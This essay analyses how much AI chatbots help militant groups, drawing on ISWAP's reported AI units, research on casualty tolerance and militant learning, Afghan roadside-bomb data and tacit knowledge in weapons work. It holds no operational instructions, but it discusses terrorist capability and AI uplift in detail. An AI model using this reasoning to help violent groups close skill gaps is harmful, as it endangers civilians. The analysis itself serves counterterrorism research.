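*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 paper by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It expects lower-level actors to become modestly more competent as AI makes familiar tactics cheaper and easier.

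They reason mostly from history. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, and groups have little reason to abandon methods that work. Inexperienced attackers often fail through stress or poor organisation, which a chatbot can't fix. These are good reasons to expect a small average effect, but they don't measure it. The prediction about lower-level actors also fits ISWAP poorly, because ISWAP gave its chatbots to commanders and engineers and kept them from ordinary fighters.

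Broekaert and Clarke reach a similar conclusion from different evidence. They studied what Islamic State supporters write online, including on the movement's main chat server, and found that supporters used AI mainly for propaganda and translation. Some supporters discussed explosives, drones and cyberattacks, but serious discussion was more common than evidence that anyone had acted on it. Broekaert and Clarke found no proof that supporters had used AI in attacks in the ways they discussed. They expect AI to make the likelier kinds of terrorism only moderately worse, though they warn that small gains in efficiency can add up.

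The search covered open channels but not private chats. ISWAP's AI units restricted access and reported to commanders, so they had no reason to discuss their work on a public server. Finding no proof there is therefore consistent with everything Juelich's interviewees told her. But it is evidence against the idea that AI was already producing a wave of capable attackers among online supporters, who would be more likely to leave traces.

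Juelich and Hersman put more weight on everyday help. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that the factions used AI as an "operational assistant" and that governments and companies should concentrate on this "operational middle ground", not only on catastrophic weapons. Hersman listed surveillance, target selection and basic bomb-making guidance among the uses she had seen, and argued that AI can remove obstacles that have traditionally complicated terrorist operations.

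All of these analysts expect AI to improve existing methods, and none claims that it has created a new kind of terrorism. They differ over how much ordinary advice helps, which depends on what was holding the group back. Even mundane advice helps a lot if it gets a group across a trench it couldn't cross before, but it doesn't help any further if the soldiers on the other side then defeat the group, as they may have done at Kukawa.

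CSIS points out that small improvements still matter when a capable group is already attacking often. If AI raised each attack's chance of success by five percentage points (an invented figure), a group making 92 attacks a year would gain an average of between four and five extra successes, while a lone attacker making one attempt would have a one-in-twenty chance of gaining any. A modest effect on each attack could therefore still lead to many deaths in northeast Nigeria.

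CSIS's case for caution also assumes that terrorist groups have strong reasons not to experiment. Byman and Subrahmanian argue that these groups stick to proven methods because failure can be fatal, and because testing wastes scarce resources and exposes them to surveillance. If the trench story is accurate, ISWAP lost eighteen fighters attempting a stunt from a film. One episode does not overturn a generalisation about terrorist groups, but a group willing to lose that many fighters in an experiment has more opportunities to use advice than the typical group CSIS describes.

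## What casualty tolerance is and where it runs out

If the testimony is right, ISWAP accepted eighteen deaths to train eight riders. We can't tell from one episode how many more deaths the faction could have borne, or whether it would have borne any for a task that put its engineers at risk. The argument's first premise, that the group can bear losses in practice, may hold only for some people and tasks.

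### Willingness to suffer as a source of power

Some military models assume that a force gives up a battle once its casualties reach a certain fraction of its strength. *Decision in Battle* (Helmbold, 1971) examines that assumption. American planners in Vietnam made a similar assumption about a whole country when they wrongly expected North Vietnam to stop fighting in the south if it suffered enough.

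The war made researchers take willingness to suffer more seriously. Rosen (1972), in *War power and the willingness to suffer*, studied 40 international wars and treated this willingness as a critical factor alongside strength. He concluded that a stronger side was still the favourite against a weaker side that was more willing to suffer, at odds of about 60 to 40. At those odds, greater tolerance gives a weaker side a real chance of winning.

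*The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam* (Mueller, 1980) estimates that the Vietnamese Communists lost 500,000 to 600,000 people in battle, or 2.5% to 3% of their prewar population. Hardly any of the hundreds of participants in international wars over the previous 160 years had lost as much as 2%. The estimate relies partly on American body counts, which many officers thought were inflated, but Mueller had already cut the official figure of about 950,000 by more than a third. He notes that a lower estimate of 444,000 deaths would still be about 2.2%.

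Mueller attributes much of this endurance to discipline and morale. Richard Betts, replying in the same journal, gives more weight to what each side stood to lose. The Communists were fighting over who would govern their own country, while Vietnam was a secondary interest for the United States. If Betts is right, tolerance depends on the objective as well as the group. Fighters who would die to hold their territory might not be willing to die practising a new way to get into one army base.

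Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, explains how a weaker side can win by outlasting a stronger one. Insurgents can't invade the stronger country or destroy its army, but they can keep the war going by accepting losses. As the war goes on, its burden divides the stronger country until the public and politicians no longer want to continue it.

This mechanism doesn't work in practice sessions. A trench is just as wide after the eighteenth death as after the first, so the deaths help the group only if the survivors get better at the task. Rosen and Mack give good reasons to think that some groups can bear extraordinary losses, but they don't show that bearing losses produces skill.

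### Members, commanders and replacements

A group's casualty tolerance has three parts: how willing members are to die, how willing commanders are to sacrifice them, and how well the group can replace the dead. A group can be high in one and low in another.

North Vietnam had all three. The American commander William Westmoreland reported that captured soldiers described funeral ceremonies their villages had held for them before they left. According to an analyst whom Mueller quotes, the North Vietnamese general Vo Nguyen Giap considered any losses bearable so long as his troops inflicted enough casualties and replacements kept coming. The army even absorbed heavy losses on the march south, where between 10% and 20% of the men reportedly died before reaching the fighting, mostly from malaria.

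But the new soldiers lacked the experience of the men they replaced. Westmoreland argued that each time North Vietnam rebuilt its units, the replacements were less well trained. After the war, a Communist captain said that only four of the 600 men in his battalion had survived. An army can keep such a battalion at full strength for years and still have very few men in it who remember what went wrong the year before.

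The American army had the opposite problem. It had far more people to draw on, since its force in Vietnam never reached a quarter of one per cent of the US population. But troops may not accept the casualties their commander is ready to accept, and many American soldiers were not willing to die in Vietnam. Mack describes mutinies, widespread desertion, and even the murder of officers intent on sending their men on dangerous patrols.

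Boko Haram's commanders sent out suicide bombers who may not have been willing to die. Warner and Matfess (2017), in *Exploding Stereotypes*, used news reports to count 434 bombers sent out between April 2011 and June 2017, of whom 349 died. At least 244 of the 434 were female, and at least 81 were children or teenagers, the youngest seven years old. The number of children and teenagers may be higher, because the reports gave no age for 300 of the bombers.

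Some of the women and girls volunteered, but the movement kidnapped, threatened or deceived many others. A defector told Matfess that "using women allows you to save your men." This was a very narrow kind of casualty tolerance, in which the movement's leaders accepted the deaths of people they considered expendable, partly to avoid losing the fighters they valued. The 349 deaths are therefore weak evidence of how many trained men the leaders would have sacrificed. Warner and Matfess also count all the movement's factions together, so their figures can't measure the tolerance of ISWAP, the faction that trained the riders.

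The number of people available seems to have mattered too. In its first two years of using suicide attacks, the movement carried out 23, all with men. Then the Nigerian government declared a state of emergency in May 2013, and Warner and Matfess found only one suicide attack over the next eleven months. They suggest that the movement, cut off from the cities and unable to consolidate its resources, perhaps could not spare any members. After it abducted 276 schoolgirls from Chibok in April 2014, it began using women and children, and the attacks multiplied.

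This sequence suggests that a group's tolerance can rise and fall within a year. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the army had also driven the movement away from its urban targets. Warner and Matfess think the leaders mainly learned from Chibok how much publicity they could get by using women and children, a lesson that has little to do with replacing losses.

People whom a group treats as expendable are also poorly suited to learning a difficult skill. Of the 434 bombers, 85 did not detonate their explosives. Security forces stopped most of the 85, but some of the women and children gave themselves up at the first opportunity. A captive forced to practise on a motorcycle could escape on it. Commanders could guard the captive, but they would still need someone who tried hard and reported honestly what had gone wrong.

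The bombings also did not become deadlier as the movement carried out more of them. The average number of people killed per bomber fell from 8.6 in 2014 to 0.8 in the first half of 2017. Soldiers and local vigilantes were getting better at stopping bombers, and Warner and Matfess warn that killing many people was not always the aim, so the decline doesn't prove that the movement learned nothing. But it shows that a group can lose hundreds of people at a task and have worse results at the end than near the beginning.

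### Deaths in attacks and deaths in practice

A group can honour a member who dies in an attack as a martyr, tell his family that he harmed the enemy, and use his death to recruit others. If he dies while practising for an attack, he has not harmed the enemy, and all the group can gain from his death is a lesson. Leaders might still call him a martyr, and in a religious movement his comrades might believe it. But they would also know that the enemy played no part in his death and that his commander had ordered the practice that killed him.

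Even deaths in battle can be useless to a cause. Mack cites a historian's remark that European armies won their colonial wars largely because local troops chose to die "en masse, and in vain". Those troops were ready to die but fought on terms that suited the Europeans.

The Provisional IRA, which fought British rule in Northern Ireland from 1969, had members who were plainly ready to die. Seven of its prisoners died in the 1981 hunger strike. Yet the organisation treated accidental deaths as a reason to change its methods. In *How terrorist groups 'learn'*, a 2015 account of a British Academy conference, Mumford reports that Paul Gill of University College London found that the IRA's attempts to innovate with bombs were killing its own members, and that worries about their safety held innovation back. The IRA moved away from one technique in the 1970s partly for this reason.

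On 28 May 1972 a bomb exploded prematurely in Anderson Street, in a Catholic part of Belfast, killing four IRA members and four civilians. The IRA depended on such neighbourhoods to shelter it, so it could lose support as well as members in an accident there.

The IRA didn't give up bombing, and it went on fighting for another quarter of a century. Its tolerance for losses over the whole campaign was high, but it would not indefinitely keep losing people to a method that killed its own bombers when other methods were available. This may be the more usual pattern. A group with several ways of reaching its goal has little reason to persist with the one that kills its own members, however brave they are.

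The Weather Underground, a small American group that opposed the Vietnam War, changed its tactics after an accident killed three of its members. On 6 March 1970, a bomb they were preparing in a New York townhouse exploded, killing Diana Oughton, Ted Gold and Terry Robbins. Two other members escaped. The group had meant to use the bomb against people at an army dance. In a statement that December, its leaders called their earlier enthusiasm for ever heavier violence a "military error". The group kept bombing for several years, but it aimed at buildings and usually gave warnings.

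The group still had other members after losing three people, so the loss alone need not have forced this change. Some of those members had moral and political doubts about killing people at a dance, and the deaths made those doubts much harder to ignore. The deaths also exposed the group, because police found more explosives in the ruins and the survivors became fugitives.

Both organisations learned from accidental deaths to stop doing what had caused them. That counts as iteration, but it is quite different from the behaviour assumed in the argument about casualty-tolerant groups, in which members see a comrade die and try nearly the same thing again.

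### What the losses use up

The most serious limit is the loss of people who have begun to learn. A group can replace them with beginners, but each beginner has to survive long enough to become skilled.

The number of beginners a group needs rises very quickly with the danger of each practice jump. Suppose, as an invented example, that a rider needs twenty practice jumps to master the trench, and that a group wants eight trained riders. If each jump carries a 5% risk of death, about 36% of riders will survive all twenty, so the group must start with about 22 riders and will lose 14. At a 10% risk it needs 66 and will lose 58. At 20% it needs nearly 700, more than the roughly 400 fighters a Boko Haram field commander has.

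A real rider's risk would probably fall as he improved, so these totals may be too high. Still, quadrupling the risk takes the task from deadly but achievable to impossible, even for commanders who don't care how many people die. A group's casualty tolerance is therefore useful mostly over a fairly narrow range of danger.

Skilled people are harder to replace than beginners. ISWAP could replace a young motorcycle rider more easily than an engineer. When a bomb-maker dies in an accident, the group may also lose his assistants and whatever knowledge he had not passed on. Large movements can hide this kind of damage. Betts writes that the Viet Cong, the Communist forces recruited in the south, used up most of their main assets in the Tet offensive of 1968. Afterwards regular North Vietnamese units did nearly all the large-scale fighting. The war continued because a second army could take over,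 and few insurgencies have one.

Morale also limits casualty tolerance. Mack traces insurgents' willingness to accept losses to their certainty that they will eventually win, which their leaders work hard to create. Trainees need a similar belief that the task is possible. It would be easier to send a ninth rider at a trench if one of the first eight had landed the jump than if all eight had died trying. If nobody succeeds early, commanders may have to rely on threats, and some trainees will desert.

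Deserters also take information with them. Outsiders know about the eighteen deaths only because a former member talked. The published accounts don't connect his departure with the training, but any group that kills its own trainees gives the others a reason to leave, and those who leave can tell outsiders about the deaths.

Equipment can run out before people do. A fatal crash probably damages the motorcycle too, though a group with mechanics and a supply of cheap motorcycles can carry on. It couldn't practise that way with a single captured vehicle it couldn't replace. Replacing losses also takes time. American officers in Vietnam saw heavy losses put Communist units out of combat for months, and a group that has lost its trainees may miss the attack they were training for.

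The remaining limit is where the group practises. Insurgents need some protection from a stronger enemy, and Mack lists popular support, the anonymity of a city, and remote mountains or forests as ways to get it. These are not equally suited to dangerous practice. Remote land can hide noise, wreckage and graves. A city protects a group only while the group attracts no attention, so a single explosion can end that protection, as it did for the Weather Underground. Popular support may keep neighbours quiet about strangers and odd deliveries, but it is unlikely to last if many accidents kill local people.

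### Who can afford deadly practice

Only one of the three kinds of actor, an insurgency with its own territory, can sustain many deadly practice attempts. Even then, it can sustain them mainly in roles that a new recruit can learn quickly and in which a failure kills one person at a time, such as riding in an assault. Making bombs, repairing captured weapons and running an AI unit don't meet these conditions, because few people do this work and the group needs them for everything else.

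A clandestine organisation as large as the IRA can survive fatal accidents over many years, but it has good reasons to avoid them and can't easily carry out a series of deadly trials in a city. For a small cell or a lone attacker, a single death can end the project. They can still practise tasks in which failure is harmless, and in those tasks an insurgency's casualty tolerance gives it no advantage over them.

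The first premise is therefore plausible for ISWAP's riders but doubtful for its engineers. This is a problem for the larger argument, because a group short of expertise would most want a chatbot's help with technical work, which is also where even an insurgency is least able to bear losing people through trial and error.

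## How militant groups learn from practice

A group that can replace its dead members still has to retain what they learned. A rider who misjudges a trench may understand his mistake before he dies, but he can't explain it to the next rider. The argument's fourth premise, that lessons outlive the people who die, therefore depends on who was watching and what they did afterwards.

### From a failure to a lesson

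In *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), a study for RAND, Brian Jackson and colleagues divide organisational learning into four processes:

- **Acquiring:** the group gets new information, either from outside or from its own members' experience.
- **Interpreting:** somebody works out what the information means and whether to act on it.
- **Distributing:** the information reaches the members who need it.
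- **Storing:** the group keeps it in a form that members can use later.

The order can vary, and a group can sometimes skip a step. Someone who sees a failure and understands it can correct it at once without telling anybody. But then only that person has the knowledge, and the group loses it if he dies. RAND treats knowledge as organisational only when the group no longer depends on particular individuals to use it.

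Learning that informers have infiltrated an organisation can involve all four steps. The Provisional IRA and Hizballah, the Lebanese Shia movement, both changed their structures to protect themselves from infiltration. A group in this position first acquires the facts that operations have failed and members are in prison. Somebody has to interpret these facts, because careless talk or bad luck could have had the same results. Leaders then have to pass on the conclusion without alerting the informer. They can store it by reorganising, for example so that each member knows fewer of the others. A recruit who joins years later follows the lesson by working in a small unit, even if nobody tells him about the arrests.

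A death or an arrest can break this chain at any point before the reorganisation. If the police catch everyone who took part in a failed operation, the leaders may never find out what went wrong. If they catch the only person who noticed that the same colleague knew about every failure, the leaders still have the facts but may not see the pattern. Once the group has reorganised, losing the person who thought of the change matters much less.

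The IRA lost technical people at both stages. It relied on an American engineer to develop one weapon, and when the authorities arrested him before he had finished, the group lost his early results. In 1987 Gabriel Cleary, its director of engineering, was caught during a failed attempt to import arms. He spent five years in prison, but the IRA kept introducing more effective weapons, and RAND concludes that other members must have shared his knowledge. A group trying something for the first time is in the same position as the IRA when it lost the engineer, because nobody has yet had time to pass anything on.

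Suicide attacks are an extreme case because the attacker can't report back, so the group needs other people to find out what happened. After a fatal practice jump, the other riders can at least see where it went wrong.

The IRA also provides the best evidence in RAND's study that a group can retain lessons after members die. Early in its campaign, its own bombs killed more of its members than the British Army did. Later, its deaths per bombing operation fell greatly, which RAND attributes to improvements in how the group made and used its bombs. A few expert bomb-makers supplied standardised parts with safety features, so other members benefited from the lessons without learning them themselves. Selection may also explain some of the fall, because the most careless bomb-makers were probably the most likely to die early.

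Jemaah Islamiyah, a Southeast Asian jihadist group, also lost members to premature explosions. Almost half of the 38 bombs it planted on Christmas Eve 2000 failed to go off, but its later bombs were more reliable. Neither group had to keep losing people at the early rate to improve, and part of the IRA's improvement was that it stopped losing them.

These examples show that groups can preserve lessons, but not how often they do. RAND chose five organisations for their reputation for innovation. It also found much more public information about how they acquired knowledge than about how they interpreted, distributed or stored it. The fourth premise depends mainly on those later steps.

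RAND counts a change as learning only if it benefits the group. Mumford uses a broader definition, under which learning the wrong lesson is still learning. The broader definition is useful here because a group can keep passing on a false lesson as easily as a true one after the person who first drew it is gone. If a rider crashes because of a mechanical fault but the onlookers blame his speed, they may teach the next ten riders to slow down.

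### Techne and métis

Some knowledge is much easier to pass on than the rest. In *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), the political scientist Michael Kenney describes five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain. He interviewed many militants, including former Guantánamo detainees and members of the British group al-Muhajiroun, along with dozens of police officers and intelligence analysts.

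Kenney uses two Greek words for what these militants needed to know. *Techne* is abstract technical knowledge that breaks down into small, logical steps. It is the same everywhere, so a manual or a training camp can teach it. *Métis* is practical know-how, which people develop gradually by doing. It depends on the place, so "cave smarts" from Afghanistan don't help much in London.

This distinction helps explain why some well-informed plotters failed. In 2007, doctors were behind failed car bombings in London and Glasgow. Two years earlier, petty criminals had carried out the London transport bombings, in which 56 people died, including the four bombers. Kenney argues that the doctors were better educated but lacked the 2005 bombers' practical skills.

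The comparison is suggestive, but it can't separate the effects of practice from those of instruction, because two of the 2005 bombers had trained in Pakistan. Familiarity with Britain can't be the whole explanation either, since the doctors had also lived and worked there. They seem to have lacked practice at the task itself. Métis therefore includes at least two kinds of knowledge, how to get by in a place and how to carry out a particular task, and a plotter can have either without the other.

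Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, two of the September 11 hijackers, had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, but they struggled even to rent an apartment in California. Al-Qaeda originally meant them to be pilots, but they could not manage to learn English or finish flight training. Al-Qaeda replaced them as pilots with men who had lived in Germany for years. Similarly, many of the people behind the 2004 Madrid train bombings had lived in Spain for a long time, and several had trafficked drugs, which gave them useful contacts and practice in avoiding the police.

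Kenney reports that some training courses let students fire their weapons or set off their bombs only on the last day, because practice can expose a plot. This lowers the risk of discovery but leaves no time to correct mistakes. Inexperienced students then make errors during the real plot, and watchful police can notice them.

*Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008), Kenney's longer account of the research, finds that militants learned mostly through hands-on training from other militants, and much less from the internet. It also finds that many conspiracies kept their members apart for security, which stopped novices from learning from experienced people. Reorganising to protect a group from informers can therefore make it harder to share later lessons. Even the Madrid bombers, whose attack succeeded, had little chance to pass on what they had learned, because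 their sloppy execution helped investigators identify them quickly.

ISWAP is less constrained, because it can practise in its own territory. But the cells Kenney studied differed from ISWAP in other ways too. His fieldwork also predates chatbots that can answer a reader's questions, so his findings about the internet may no longer hold.

### Whether faster attacks mean better attackers

Case studies can show how a group learned something, but not how much groups generally improve with practice. Several researchers have tried to study that improvement using the dates of attacks.

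Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, examined coalition deaths in individual provinces of Afghanistan and Iraq. They called a day fatal if hostile action killed at least one coalition soldier in the province, and fitted the gaps between fatal days with a formula:

T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b)

T(1) is the number of days between the first two fatal days, T(n) is the length of the nth gap, and b sets how quickly the gaps shrink. If T(1) is 100 days and b is 0.5, the tenth gap is 100 divided by the square root of 10, or about 32 days.

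| Gap | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days |
| 4th | 100 days | 50 days | 25 days |
| 10th | 100 days | 32 days | 10 days |
| 25th | 100 days | 20 days | 4 days |

The final paper, which Johnson and colleagues published in *Science* in July 2011, extended the analysis to terrorist groups around the world.

Researchers had already used the same kind of curve to describe how factories and surgical teams get faster with experience, so it was natural to read the curve as evidence of learning. In Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice* (2011), the lead author, physicist Neil Johnson, said that for insurgents too "practice makes perfect". The political science blog The Monkey Cage (2011) attributed the shrinking gaps to insurgents becoming more proficient.

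Johnson was more careful by September, when he replied to critics in *Escalation, timing and severity of insurgent and terrorist events* (Johnson, 2011) that the results did not depend on learning. He and his colleagues had chosen the term "progress curve" to avoid implying learning. The gaps could also shrink because the insurgents had recruited more people or the army had changed what it was doing.

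The formula measures how often fatal days occur. It can't measure skill, because the researchers left out attacks that killed no soldiers, which happened almost every day. Suppose a group attacks every ten days and kills a soldier in one attack out of ten, causing a fatal day about every 100 days. If the gap falls to 32 days, the group may have become about three times as good at attacking, or it may be attacking about three times as often with the same success rate. A researcher would need to count the failed attacks to tell which.

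Johnson and colleagues' own explanation doesn't require learning either. They imagine a race in which the insurgents' lead over the army goes up or down one step at a time, as if decided by a coin toss. After n steps, the typical size of the lead is proportional to the square root of n. If fatal days become more frequent in proportion to the lead, the gaps between them shrink with b equal to 0.5. Values for real provinces were scattered around 0.5, and the researchers attribute the scatter to one side adapting better than the other. But chance alone would produce the midpoint of 0.5 in places where the insurgents happened to get ahead.

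Only about half of all provinces had enough fatal days to draw a curve, and places where the army got ahead had too few. The curves therefore mostly leave out groups that practised without success, which matters when reading them as evidence of learning. Even in two provinces that had enough fatal days, Kabul and Zabul, fatal attacks stayed at a steady rate, according to Scientific American.

The formula can still help with prediction. Provinces with a longer first gap tended to have a higher b, so Johnson and colleagues could estimate later fatal days from the first gap alone, sometimes years ahead. An army could use such a forecast without knowing whether recruitment, skill or its own mistakes caused the pattern.

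In *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, Clauset and Gleditsch (2009; final version 2012) studied 910 groups active between 1968 and 2008. The median gap between attacks was 124 days after a group's first attack, 35 days by the twelfth and 21 days by the twenty-fifth. They favour recruitment as the explanation for the shortening gaps.

Clauset and Gleditsch compare a growing militant group to a factory that adds production lines. In their model, each attack attracts recruits, the recruits form new cells, and all the cells plan attacks at the same time. If one cell needs 100 days to prepare an attack, ten cells will together produce one every ten days on average, even though no cell has become faster.

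They support this with estimates of group size, which show that larger groups tended to have shorter gaps between deadly attacks. They also found that attacks did not become deadlier with experience. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, while deadly attacks by groups that had already carried out more than 100 attacks killed 5.1. If practice had made groups much more skilled, we might expect the later attacks to kill more people. This is only moderate evidence against learning, because groups don't always aim to kill as many people as possible, and targets may have become better protected.

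The growth explanation has weaknesses too. The size estimates were rough and gave only each group's maximum size between 1998 and 2005, so they can show that big groups attack more often, but not that a group grew before it sped up. Johnson objects that nobody has reliable figures for the number of insurgents in each Afghan province, so the explanation is hard to test there. Most groups also never got past ten attacks, so the shorter gaps between later attacks come from the minority that survived, which may have been faster from the start.

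Clauset and Gleditsch argue that learning played a lesser role partly because their fitted value of b is 1.0, the value their model predicts if growth per attack stays constant. But slower growth combined with some learning could give the same value. Growth and learning probably both contribute, and how much each contributes can't be determined from attack dates alone.

A group can also attack less often while it prepares something more ambitious. *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks* found that, in the run-up to unusually deadly attacks, the gaps between attacks shortened over the first half and lengthened over the second. A group that stops to practise for a difficult attack could therefore appear to be getting worse.

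The recent rise in ISWAP's recorded attacks is also a change in tempo. More fighters could explain it even if the average fighter was no more skilled than before. If the faction was replacing experienced men with beginners, its skill could have fallen while its tempo rose.

### Roadside bombs in Afghanistan

*Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2018), a study of roadside bombs in Afghanistan, comes closer to measuring skill because it includes many of the failures. It uses declassified US military records of 94,679 events between 2006 and 2014. About 39% were explosions. In the rest, security forces found planted bombs, or bombs or bomb materials in storage.

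The researchers asked whether bombs became less likely to explode over the period, and whether those that exploded became less likely to kill or injure anyone. They compared bombs in the same small area and the same month of the year, so that a shift in the location or season of the fighting would not look like a change in effectiveness. They also separated targets into coalition forces, Afghan soldiers with and without coalition support, and Afghan police.

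A change in who was being attacked accounted for much of the apparent large increase in the harm bombs caused over the whole period. Afghan troops, who usually travelled in ordinary pickup trucks, were replacing coalition troops in armoured vehicles. The share of explosions causing casualties was close to 50% for Afghan soldiers with coalition support and about 75% for those without.

The researchers found no meaningful decline in the bombs' effectiveness against coalition forces. The chance of a bomb exploding didn't change significantly in one statistical model and rose slightly in another, equivalent to going from 37% to 40%. The chance that an explosion caused coalition casualties also stayed about the same or rose a little.

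Yet the United States was spending about $4 billion a year on research and development against these bombs, and from 2007 it allocated another $50 billion for bomb-resistant vehicles in Iraq and Afghanistan. Insurgents responded with changes that cost them little or nothing. Trebbi and colleagues conclude that the insurgents learned fast enough to cancel out the new defences.

The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove the insurgents learned, because nobody knows what would have happened without the spending on defences. If the defences were useless, the bombs would have remained equally effective even if the insurgents had learned nothing. The researchers think this unlikely, because accounts from the war describe equipment that worked until the insurgents adapted to it. They spent more than two years trying to get detailed data on the defences declassified, but it was too sensitive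 to release. They therefore had to infer that the insurgents had learned from the fact that the bombs didn't become less effective.

The Afghan police are a partial comparison group because their equipment changed little. Explosions became more likely to cause casualties among them over the period, which suggests that the bombs were improving and that the coalition's defences were limiting the bombs' effect on its own troops. Trebbi and colleagues estimate that the defences prevented 849 attacks from causing casualties, assuming that coalition casualty rates would otherwise have risen as the police's did. Dividing their lower estimate of the defences' cost, $80 billion, by 849 gives about $94 million per attack.

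They call these figures conjectures. A weakness of the comparison is that the police may have taken on more dangerous work as coalition troops withdrew, which could have raised their casualties even if the bombs had not improved.

In 2020, Trebbi and colleagues published a later version that adds a formal model in which both sides innovate. The paper reasonably describes the records as consistent with insurgent learning.

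If the insurgents did learn, their knowledge survived eight years of war in which coalition forces killed and captured many of them, which supports the fourth premise. But the records don't show which lessons came from people who died, or how many bomb-makers died in accidents. Insurgents could also learn from failed attacks in which they lost only the bomb, a much smaller loss than a rider's death in a motorcycle crash.

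The knowledge also seems to have been unevenly spread. The bombs were less effective in winter, when nearly all full-time fighters left for Pakistan. The researchers think the most capable bomb-makers and the specialists who planted the bombs were among those who left. If so, the fighters who stayed behind couldn't match them, even after years of war. The movement may have preserved its lessons mainly by keeping its experts alive in Pakistan, where the coalition could not easily reach them, rather than by teaching everybody else.

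Lessons can also go out of date. Trebbi and colleagues describe how an American infantry division in the Mekong Delta developed successful helicopter tactics by trial and error during the Vietnam War. The Viet Cong then changed how they fought, and the tactics worked less well. A trench is easier to learn from because it stays the same between attempts unless the army widens it.

### Learning from trainers and allies

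Militant groups can learn from each other's mistakes. Mumford reports that the IRA trained members of the Basque group ETA, the Colombian guerrilla group FARC and MK, the armed wing of the African National Congress. Later Irish republican groups, such as the Real IRA, also benefited from lessons the Provisional IRA had learned through its members' deaths, and didn't have to lose members of their own to learn them.

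Groups can also copy others without contacting them. According to Trebbi and colleagues, al-Qaeda modelled its 2000 attack on the American warship USS Cole on a widely reported attack five years earlier by the Tamil Tigers, a Sri Lankan separatist group. Copying this way takes almost no resources, but RAND points out that observers see only the results of an operation and may miss much of what they would need to repeat it. The film that gave ISWAP the idea of jumping trenches had the same limitation.

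A trainer can fill in more detail and correct a student before a mistake becomes fatal. However, what worked for the trainer may not suit the student's circumstances. Hizballah's state sponsors supplied it with missiles and taught its fighters to use them, but fighting as they had been taught left them exposed to counterattack. Although the training helped, the group still had to work out its own methods from experience of fighting on its own ground.

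When a trainer is available, learning from him usually costs fewer lives than trial and error, and a group that can't bear losses can do it too. Casualty tolerance therefore helps a group mainly with tasks that nobody it trusts already knows how to do. ISWAP's foreign trainers taught its commanders to use AI, but the published accounts don't mention anyone who could teach its riders to jump a motorcycle.

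## Tacit knowledge and what written advice leaves out

If ISWAP's riders learned to jump the trench without a teacher, they must have learned something from practice that they could not have learned from the film or the chatbot's answer. Whether vague advice is enough for a group therefore depends on how much of the missing knowledge its members can learn through practice.

Researchers who study nuclear and biological weapons have long argued that written instructions leave out so much that a group without experienced people will probably struggle or fail. Others now argue that this barrier is weaker than it seems, because chatbots can put much of the missing knowledge into words.

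### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, developed the idea of tacit knowledge in two books from 1958 and 1966. Dennis quotes his summary, "we can know more than we can tell," in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. Polanyi's best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers left, which brings the bicycle upright again. Most cyclists can't state this rule, and a beginner who memorises it will still fall off.

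Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition by Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie of the University of Edinburgh. They call knowledge explicit if people can put it into words or symbols and so pass it on without meeting. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" formulated in this way. The difference between "has not been" and "cannot be" matters for AI because a chatbot could repeat unwritten knowledge once someone wrote it down, but a chatbot that works only in words can't pass on knowledge that nobody can write down.

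In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins separates these cases into three kinds of tacit knowledge: relational, somatic and collective. His work on the subject began in the early 1970s with a study of how scientists learned to build a new type of laser.

### Relational knowledge

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could put into words but hasn't. Sometimes people keep it secret. In other cases the expert doesn't realise that the learner needs to hear it, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". An experienced laboratory worker may know that one incubator runs hot in warm weather and never think to tell a newcomer. Much of what the laser builders had to learn from each other was relational tacit knowledge.

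Experts are bad at noticing what their own instructions leave out. Kathleen Vogel's 2013 article in a CIA journal, *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, cites the observation that as people master a procedure, they stop mentioning the skills it requires when they describe it. Manual writers also tend to assume that their readers are already competent.

A chatbot can supply relational knowledge that the manual leaves out, if somebody has written it down elsewhere. The user can also ask it specific questions, but somebody who doesn't suspect the incubator won't ask about it, and no chatbot has information about that particular machine until the user provides it. In *Beyond the Desk* (2026), an interview study of working scientists, one participant said AI could help with small pieces of an experiment but couldn't plan a whole one, because that required detailed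 knowledge of the laboratory's layout. A scientist could describe the layout to the AI, though, so at least part of this obstacle is relational too.

Practice can also recover missing details, but sometimes very slowly. Suppose a bread recipe leaves out three details, each with four plausible options. A baker who can tell only whether the whole loaf worked might need as many as 64 loaves (4 × 4 × 4) to find the right combination. Someone who already bakes that bread could supply the details by answering three questions. A teacher is therefore useful but not essential. A teacher's main advantage is being able to watch the learner and mention what is missing before the learner knows to ask.

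### Somatic knowledge

Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. In *Tacit Knowledge*, a 2026 essay for the blog Second Thoughts, Abi Olvera gives the example of using a pipette, the precise dropper biologists use to move small amounts of liquid. A written protocol may include an instruction to pipette gently, but how gently depends on the liquid and the pipette. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get it right.

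Collins thinks that people could in principle explain somatic knowledge completely. But an explanation doesn't necessarily help a learner. An engineer might use a complete account of cycling to build a robot that can ride a bicycle, while a child who read the same account would still have to practise. So even if experts can put a skill into words, it doesn't follow that anyone can learn it by reading.

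A chatbot can help with physical skills only indirectly, for example by suggesting what to practise or what a mistake might mean. Demonstration may help more. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. An AI model that watches through a camera may eventually be able to guide a learner's hand movements, although an early version that Los Alamos researchers tried made basic mistakes.

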